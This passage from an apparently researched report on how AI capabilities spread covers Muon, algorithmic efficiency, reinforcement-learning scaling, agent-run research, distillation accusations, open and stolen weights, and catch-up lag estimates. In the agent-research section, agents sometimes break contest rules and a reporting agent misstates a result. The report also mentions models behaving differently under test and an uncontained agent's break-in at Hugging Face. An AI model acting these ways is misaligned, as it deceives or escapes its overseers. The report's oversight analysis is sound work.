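The gain doesn't carry over to every kind of training, though. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested Muon in training models to act over many steps. Muon helped when its changes to the weights were scaled in one particular way and the learning rate was aggressive, but better tuning of AdamW narrowed the difference. The gain disappeared when the changes were the same size as AdamW's, as in Moonshot's correction. A follower that copied Moonshot's version for this kind of training would have gained nothing, and would have needed its own trials to find that out.

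### Gains that appear only at scale

Muon's advantage was already visible in a model that almost anyone can afford to train. Other methods appear to give only modest gains at that size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small modern model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

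Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs, a standard design before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else together added 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,400, which is most of the way to 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. For someone still training at the smallest compute budgets, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that the paper attributes to hardware.

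These are long extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million weights, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. If the pattern holds, a rich follower gets more out of the same published idea than a poor one, and a follower with little compute may test a good idea, see a small gain, and drop it.

The second effect has limits, because the transformer was cheap to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. The gain was visible at that size and later became much larger.

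Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed hardly any computing work, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. He concludes that limits on compute, including US export controls, are unlikely to slow innovation much.

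That conclusion goes further than the count supports. Barnett included only published successes, and he acknowledges that the count leaves out failed attempts and later tests on large models. In the invented example above, finding the one good idea cost $100 million, although testing it cost only $2 million. The compute needed is also growing, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that needed a noticeable amount, and on that trend the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100 chips. But his data do fit the story of Muon, since many useful methods start with small experiments and anyone who can read the paper can try the methods.

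Reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, has its own version of the scale problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

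Here C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe with a higher ceiling may improve more slowly at first. For example, two invented recipes both start at 20 per cent, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 55 per cent and an M of 1,000 chip-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 65 per cent and an M of 4,000. The first leads by 37.5 per cent to 29 after 1,000 chip-hours, but the second leads by 56 to 53 after 16,000. A developer that could afford only the 1,000-hour test would pick the first recipe, even though the second does better with more compute.

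Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Longer answers and larger batches both slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling later. Even a detail like calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent with one of their early recipes.

But Khatri and colleagues also found a less expensive way to compare recipes. With a stable recipe, they could fit the curve to the first half of a run and predict the second half closely, up to 100,000 chip-hours. A developer can therefore compare the likely ceilings of several recipes and pay for only one long run. Khatri and colleagues published their recipe and the code for fitting the curves, so followers can do this too. They still need thousands of chip-hours per recipe, because data from the first 1,500 or so are too noisy to use. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its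 chips, 4,000 hours would cost $8,000. A company can afford that, but it is hard for many university groups, and Khatri and colleagues say the cost of large experiments has sidelined them.

### Who can afford to be wrong

Most experiments fail, so a developer with little compute has to choose carefully which ones to run. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that a shortage of compute leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas. She cites this, along with much lower salaries, as a reason those laboratories struggle to attract researchers now working in the United States. If she is right, a shortage of compute both limits the experiments a follower can run and makes it harder to hire the people who would think of them.

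The cost of experiments would push followers towards methods that others have already tested, and Muon suited them well. Moonshot is a partial exception, since it used its own compute to find out why Muon failed at scale and then published the answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up, acknowledges that leading companies may keep some of their innovations to themselves, which would slow smaller developers' progress.

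The kind of experiment that matters is changing as well. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. The 2026 figures are projections, and neither company has published such a breakdown. The shift helps a follower at first, because it can take an open base model and run post-training trials for thousands of dollars. But if the leaders now put most of their compute into post-training, the gains from post-training at the largest scale may soon cost far more than a follower can pay.

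### When AI agents run the trials

Someone also has to set up each trial, watch it and decide what to try next. AI agents can now do part of that work. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for such research, ran two agents on Jordan's contest for about two weeks, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Starting from Muon, the agents tried to reduce the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a set accuracy. Together they did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The best human record was 2,990 steps, and Claude reduced it to 2,930.

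The improvement was 2 per cent, and each trial took about 1.4 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the 10,000 trials would have cost about $28,000 in chip time, plus fees for the agents. No human team would try that many variations by hand for a gain of that size.

The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known techniques, but poor at coming up with new ideas. When Prime Intellect required every proposal to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. They made progress by combining what human contestants had posted. They also made mistakes that a good researcher would avoid. They dropped promising methods without first adjusting the learning rate, and one of them often stopped runs too early. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules of the contest. These were models from May 2026, and later ones may be better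 at coming up with new ideas.

For now, agents of this kind resemble very fast followers, taking a published idea and finding out within days how to get the most from it. That should speed up the spread of new methods, since anyone can use the same agents. It may most help companies with few staff, such as DeepSeek, which according to Qian had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

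Agents don't provide compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which a model's ability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, ability is 25. If agents raise A to 100, ability stays at 25, because T is the limit. Doubling T to 10 raises ability to 100, even with the old methods. Real methods surely fall somewhere between this case and one in which compute doesn't matter. But the more their gains depend on scale, the more AI-run research favours developers that already have the chips to use the results. Agents probably narrow the gap between developers in small trials but maintain or widen it in large ones.

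### Adoption before anyone has studied the risks

Cheap trials raise a safety concern because a method could spread through the industry before anyone knows its side effects. A short trial shows whether a method improves scores, but not whether it makes a model harder to oversee, for instance because people can no longer follow the model's written reasoning or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Finding that out takes separate studies, often on a finished model, and developers don't have to run them before adopting the method.

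Muon's history supports the timing part of this argument. Jordan's contest ranks entries by speed or by number of steps, and the companies that adopted Muon wanted better models for less compute. In February 2026, after Moonshot had used Muon for a year, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* still described the theory behind it as "largely obscure". In October 2026, 20 months after Moonshot's paper, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* reported a side effect in mixture-of-experts models, a very common type of large model. These models divide their layers into many sub-networks and send each word to only a few of them, and the training software has to keep the load even across the sub-networks.

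An uneven load is an efficiency problem, however, and none of these papers links Muon to any loss of safety. Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that a model's scores can improve while oversight gets harder. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read as its mathematics improved, and GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. DeepSeek and Z.ai each saw the side effect before release, and DeepSeek had an obvious reason to fix unreadable answers, because customers would have noticed them. We can't tell from either case how often developers miss a side effect that is harder to spot.

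AI-run trials could make this worse, because people see less of what happens. Prime Intellect used a third agent, built on Claude, to report on the other two. It gave the OpenAI agent's best result as 3,027 steps, although the logs contained a run at 2,949. It later explained that the OpenAI agent had not formally submitted that run, though nobody had told the reporting agent to leave such runs out. The error was harmless, but a person caught it only by going back to the data.

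Cost also affects how cautious developers are. In the invented example, the leader spends $100 million to find a method and the follower spends $6 million to confirm it. If a proper study of the method's effect on oversight costs $20 million, it raises the leader's bill by a fifth and more than quadruples the follower's. A follower under pressure to save money would be tempted to assume that the leader has already studied the effect. If the leader has done so and publishes the results, the follower gets the study for free, just as it got the method, but the results may not hold for its own model.

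Cheap trials also help safety researchers, which is the best reply to the argument. Someone who suspects that Muon affects oversight can compare two small models, one trained with it and one without. Anyone can use Moonshot's half-trained models to see how the effect develops. Agents can do some of the work. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses them to improve interpretability tools, which help a reader understand how a model reaches its output, by trying many candidates and scoring each with a set of tests. This is a small start, and it requires a test that a program can score. Jordan's contest has one, the number of steps to a fixed accuracy, but oversight has no agreed equivalent. A safety result from a small model, like a gain in efficiency, also may not hold in a large one.

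## Can a developer get the abilities without repeating the research?

A follower that adopts a leader's method still has to run its own trials and train its own model. It can skip much of that work by taking abilities from a model that another developer has already trained. It can train its own model on that model's outputs, build on weights the developer has released, or steal weights the developer has kept private.

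### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. The developer sends the teacher many questions in the area that it wants to improve, and saves the answers.
2. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running any code they contain.
3. The training software goes through each remaining answer word by word and adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

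At each word, the software measures the student's error as

error = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's word. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the error falls to 0.22.

A 1,000-word answer therefore provides 1,000 corrections, while reinforcement learning of the kind behind DeepSeek-R1 provides only one score for a whole attempt. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), written for the US company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes distillation's efficient use of compute to this denser feedback.

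A student can learn from the teacher's reasoning and its judgements about which answers are better, as well as from its final answers (OpenAI, *Combatting adversarial distillation*). The reasoning is especially valuable because it can contain steps that the answer leaves out, which is one reason OpenAI hides it from users. The judgements are useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek used Claude as a scoring model by having it grade answers against set criteria. A follower can therefore combine distillation with its own reinforcement learning, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which one produced an ability.

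Distillation is a common technique that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and many open-weight models have licences that allow it. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls these uses authorised, and calls distillation adversarial when it breaks the teacher model's terms of use or relies on covert access. The Forum is the leading developers' industry body, so they helped decide which uses count as adversarial.

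A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. If the teacher gave "therefore" 60 per cent and "so" 35 per cent, the student can learn that both are fine. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so its student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

Training examples made from another model's answers can be cheap. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese documents, including research papers, patents and job advertisements. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe how they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba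 engineer told Reuters that a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it in later training. The team still has to pay for the training, and the model it trains doesn't acquire all the abilities of the model that produced the answers.

### Why the safeguards stay behind

Request filters, monitoring and account closures are part of the service around a closed model, so a new model trained on the closed model's answers cannot learn them.

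Refusals are different because they come from the teacher's weights and appear in its answers, so a student could learn to refuse if its examples included refusals. But a follower that wants a better programming model will mostly ask harmless programming questions, and it has no use for refusals. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training.

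This matters even if the teacher never answered a harmful question. OpenAI points out that a student trained on ordinary programming and defensive security work may learn skills that also help an attacker.

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* summarises an internal OpenAI study that trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most compute that OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less compute. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking ability. The results support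 this conclusion only weakly, and they also suggest that a student can learn a good deal from what any customer can see.

A follower can add its own safeguards, as Z.ai tried to do with GLM-5.3. Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is partly a prediction about how its competitors will behave, and Anthropic reports no tests of those models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that distillation was not a serious commercial threat to the company. He worried much more that another model could acquire dangerous abilities without the restrictions that go with them, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*. A chief executive has reasons to play down a threat to sales, but the two concerns are separate. A follower could take many of Anthropic's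 customers by copying Claude's programming style without making anyone less safe, or it could create a danger by copying hacking skills into a model that hardly anybody buys.

### Do other traits carry over?

If a student can fail to pick up its teacher's refusals, it may fail to pick up other habits too. CTGT, a small company in San Francisco, tested this with political censorship in July 2026. Semafor reported that CTGT trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses many politically sensitive questions or answers them in China's favour. CTGT wanted to know whether the student would acquire this habit through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from examples that don't openly show it.

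CTGT used 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Models from four US companies judged the answers. The student did not pick up the censorship. Asked about the detention of Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of the camps, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held people in "internment-type facilities". CTGT's distilled models also did well on tests of financial reasoning, the skill the company was trying to transfer.

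The study disproves the claim that censorship always carries over by providing a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often censorship carries over, because CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also doesn't explain why the censorship didn't carry over in this case. The student may have retained information about China from its earlier training. CTGT sells distilled models, so it gains if buyers stop worrying about inherited traits, although it says the models it sells to customers do not use Chinese ones.

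Semafor's writer concluded that if censorship is so easy to lose, other restrictions are too. That may be right, but CTGT did not test how the student model responded to dangerous requests.

Some traits seem to transfer. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, users noticed that it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This could be a result of distillation, but the web also contains many conversations with Claude, and the training data of any model trained on web text may include some of them.

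### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they were targeting Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

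In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives the figures for that campaign.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved was working together.

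| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million exchanges, nearly 25,000 accounts |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days, 5,380 accounts |
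| September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, among others | 16,000 requests in two days, more than 4,000 users |

All these numbers come from the accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the accusations to argue for those limits in its February post. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming each company and described the kinds of evidence it had, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

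OpenAI published less. It did not give a success rate, identify the targeted models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

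SCSP, a US think tank that wants to protect America's lead in AI, added Anthropic's February and June figures to get more than 44.8 million exchanges. SCSP also has a reason to raise alarm, but it calls the numbers allegations that nobody has independently verified. The Reuters documents are better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, because many of them come from the developers and researchers themselves. They don't confirm the accusers' counts or the use of fake accounts.

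In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot and the Chinese government have both responded, and Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company would have had to train a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Experts complained that Kratsios had given no evidence, and argued that using a model's outputs is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in them.

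In September, after three US security agencies issued their own warning about six companies, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. It called distillation a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that the technique is widely used and legitimate. The dispute is about whether these companies deceived their suppliers, which the ministry's description of the technique doesn't settle.

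Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used Claude at all. Moonshot could have spent months training on the output of earlier Claude models, and a last round of training on new examples can be quick. The group behind the small reasoning model s1 finished its training round in less than half an hour.

Most of the activity OpenAI found came too late to help make K3, though it could have helped with a later model. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release.

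### How much of a follower's ability does distillation explain?

Anthropic claims that the laboratories it accused owe their rapid progress "in significant part" to abilities taken from American models. An article in Just Security similarly concludes that China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, though the article relies largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Neither source measures how much the taken abilities contributed.

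Millions of exchanges could clearly make a difference in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves, but they could not replace pre-training, which uses billions or trillions of examples. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples in a later stage of R1's training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth of it. The comparison is rough because one long programming task can take dozens of exchanges and the developer may throw many answers away.

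Several developers accused of distillation have published new methods, such as DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero and Moonshot's corrections to Muon, which they wouldn't have needed if they had relied entirely on distillation. K3 divides its work among 896 sub-networks and uses much less memory than usual when writing long answers, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. A developer can't learn such design choices by training on another model's answers.

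TecnoAndroid also describes a study in which K3 was much better at predicting and continuing Claude's reasoning than other open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is stronger evidence of training on Claude's outputs than a model calling itself Claude. It is also consistent with K3 having an original design, because Moonshot could have built its own model and then trained it partly on Claude's outputs.

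Distillation might also explain K3's weakness on hard exploits, meaning attacks on difficult targets, but a poor score on them doesn't reveal how a developer trained its model. A student model learns best what its teacher model shows it often, and a teacher that refuses to write attacks will show few of them. GLM-5.3 had a similar weakness, though, and Z.ai credits that model's gains to practice in controlled environments. Hard exploits may be difficult to learn by any method.

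Followers also buy abilities openly. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies that supply Chinese laboratories with training data, in sales worth roughly half a billion dollars. Some of this data consists of training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. A model uses reinforcement learning to learn from its own attempts at these tasks, so it doesn't need a teacher model's answers. If a Chinese model suddenly gets better at programming, the cause could be distillation, a purchased environment, the laboratory's own research or all three.

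SCSP makes the same point about the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Test scores don't show how much of a laboratory's progress is its own and how much came from distillation. The evidence best fits the view that distillation is a useful supplement for developers that already have strong base models and skilled staff. If the accusers stopped it completely, those developers would still advance, though probably more slowly.

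### Building on released weights

A developer that downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities at once, without having to collect its answers to many questions, and can adapt it with a small amount of extra training. American companies do this too. According to Semafor, Cursor, which makes programming tools, drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

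A downloaded model is also a convenient source of training data for another model. Anyone who runs the downloaded model on their own machines can read its full reasoning and record the probabilities behind every word, and no supplier can notice or object. A leading developer therefore gains less from hiding its own model's reasoning once a comparable open-weight model exists.

A developer can't recall a model once it has released the weights, because each download is a complete copy that works without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete its own copy, ask a hosting site to do the same, or change the licence for new users, but none of this affects copies that people have already downloaded. They can pass those copies on, and keep using them even if the developer releases a safer version. A developer that keeps its weights private, by contrast, can still release them later.

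Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. When OpenAI discovered the July campaign, it banned accounts and changed how its service handled hidden reasoning. Z.ai's last chance to do anything comparable with GLM-5.3 was during the two-week delay before its release, because afterward it could improve only future versions.

Even careful tests can't cover everything people may later do with a model's weights. Somebody with enough compute and skill could train any downloaded model further, as Z.ai did to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A developer that tests only the model as it stands may therefore release weights that are safe at the time but give someone else a good start on a dangerous model.

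### Stealing weights

A follower would gain more by stealing the leader's model than by distilling it. The follower would have the exact model immediately, without having to train a student model, and the leader couldn't recall it any more than it could recall a released model.

A model's weights are easy to carry. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, so if each takes up one byte, the model is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Running a model that large takes many expensive chips, so stealing the weights is mainly useful to governments, companies and well-funded criminals.

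Little is publicly known about how well the leading companies protect their weights. They have reason to keep the details secret, since a full description would help a thief, but outsiders then have to take their assurances on trust. A lack of reported thefts would not prove much either, because a thief would want to stay unnoticed, and a company might not discover the theft or might prefer not to announce it.

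Model weights have leaked in at least one well-known case. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. This was easier than stealing them from a company's own computers, because Meta had already sent the files to many people. Meta couldn't stop copies from circulating after the leak, just as it couldn't have after an official release.

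Models that are better at hacking could make it easier to steal another model's weights. A leading developer now has to protect its weights from attackers who may be using a downloaded model like GLM-5.3. It also has to protect them from any of its own agents that it fails to contain, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

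## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

Anyone who downloads or steals a model has its abilities the same day, but a developer that trains its own has to wait until it has enough money and good enough methods to match the leader. The capability lag is the time between the release of a leader's model and the release of the first follower model that performs as well on the same tests. Recent estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models range from about three to seven months, which is shorter than one would expect from the difference in spending.

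### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as a conversion in two steps. Money buys computing operations, and the operations produce a model with a certain performance:

operations = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(operations)

Here f_h is the price of hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer's methods get from a given number of operations. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93 per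 cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys higher performance for leaders as well as followers (the performance effect).

Suppose, using invented figures, that today's best model costs $100 million to train and that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of four each year. A company with $10 million can match it after 20 months, and a research group with $100,000 can do so after five years. But by the time the company catches up, the leader can spend $100 million on a model that would cost $1 billion to train today, so the leader's budget still buys ten times as much as the company's.

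Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and then to become achievable for more and more developers. Specialised models can be an exception. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a risky biological model could come from a developer that is far behind in general-purpose AI.

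### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

Pilz and colleagues draw the two effects as curves without numbers, but a rough figure follows if the cost falls at a steady rate. Let C be what the leader paid for its model, and let the cost of matching that model fall by a factor g each year. After t years a follower has to pay

cost = C ÷ gᵗ

A follower whose budget is C ÷ K, meaning one K-th of the leader's, can afford the model once gᵗ has grown to equal K. Solving for t gives

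lag in years = ln K ÷ ln g

| Follower's budget | Cost falls 4-fold a year | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 40 months | 20 months | 13 months |

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. Poorer followers are therefore closer behind than their budgets might suggest, provided they can use the same methods and have the staff to apply them.

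Followers' budgets usually grow too. If a follower's budget grows by a factor s each year, the lag becomes ln K ÷ (ln g + ln s). For a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget (K = 10), if costs fall 4-fold each year (g = 4) and its budget triples each year (s = 3), the lag shrinks from 20 months to 11.

The follower still gains no ground on the leader's newest model if the leader's budget grows equally fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has only 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

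### When followers do better or worse than this

The formula assumes that extra spending always improves a leader's performance. This fails when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so richer developers have had almost nothing left to gain for two decades. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where further improvement stops mattering, as with a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases. Near a ceiling, followers close the gap completely. But in a direct contest, such as algorithmic trading, even a small remaining lead can be worth a lot.

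Leaders can lengthen the lag by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips and get them more cheaply than outsiders do. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 16-fold a year inside the leading companies but only 4-fold for everyone else, a follower with a tenth of the budget waits 20 months, instead of the ten it would wait if its costs fell as fast as the leaders'.

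Released weights shorten the lag, because a follower that starts from somebody else's base model pays only for the rest of the training. Suppose the leader spent $20 million of its $100 million on post-training, and the follower has $10 million and a free base model as good as the leader's. The follower now has to match $20 million of work instead of $100 million, so K, the ratio of that cost to its budget, falls from 10 to 2. If costs fall 4-fold each year, the wait drops from 20 months to six. Distillation also shortens the lag, by making the remaining training cheaper.

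### How fast the cost falls

The size of g matters a great deal, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. For years the usual figure came from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which found that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Because chips also got cheaper, the dollar cost fell roughly 4-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and finds a similar fall in compute of 3.5-fold a year.

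*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level on the index, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them to see how fast the minimum fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by judgement was about 60-fold, which means that the compute needed halved every two months. After considering other evidence, the author expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

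Also in December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues) scored models differently and found efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates but "broadly consistent" with them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author, agreed in an online discussion that 3-fold is too low for the kind of progress MIRI measured.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The 3-fold figure covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it misses the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can reuse what worked and may have better data. Epoch AI thinks better data could account for most of what people call algorithmic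 progress. It also says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can shift estimates by close to a factor of ten.

MIRI's figure may also be too high for some uses. If developers have trained newer models for the tests in the index, those models will seem to need less compute than they do for real work. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

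### What a lag of four months implies

Edwards and Emberson (2026) give the best-known recent figure in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models had been an average of four months behind state-of-the-art closed models.

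The lag formula can be rearranged to show how large a difference in budget a four-month lag can explain. Over four months, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 1.6 if it falls 4-fold a year, 2.5 if it falls 16-fold and 3.9 if it falls 60-fold. So even at the fastest estimate, the follower would need about a quarter of the leader's budget.

Known differences in training compute are often larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0, well within the margin of error. For a developer with an eleventh of the compute, the formula predicts a lag of seven months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year, ten months at 16-fold and more than two years at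 3-fold. However, Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and an error of a factor of two or three would substantially change the predicted lags.

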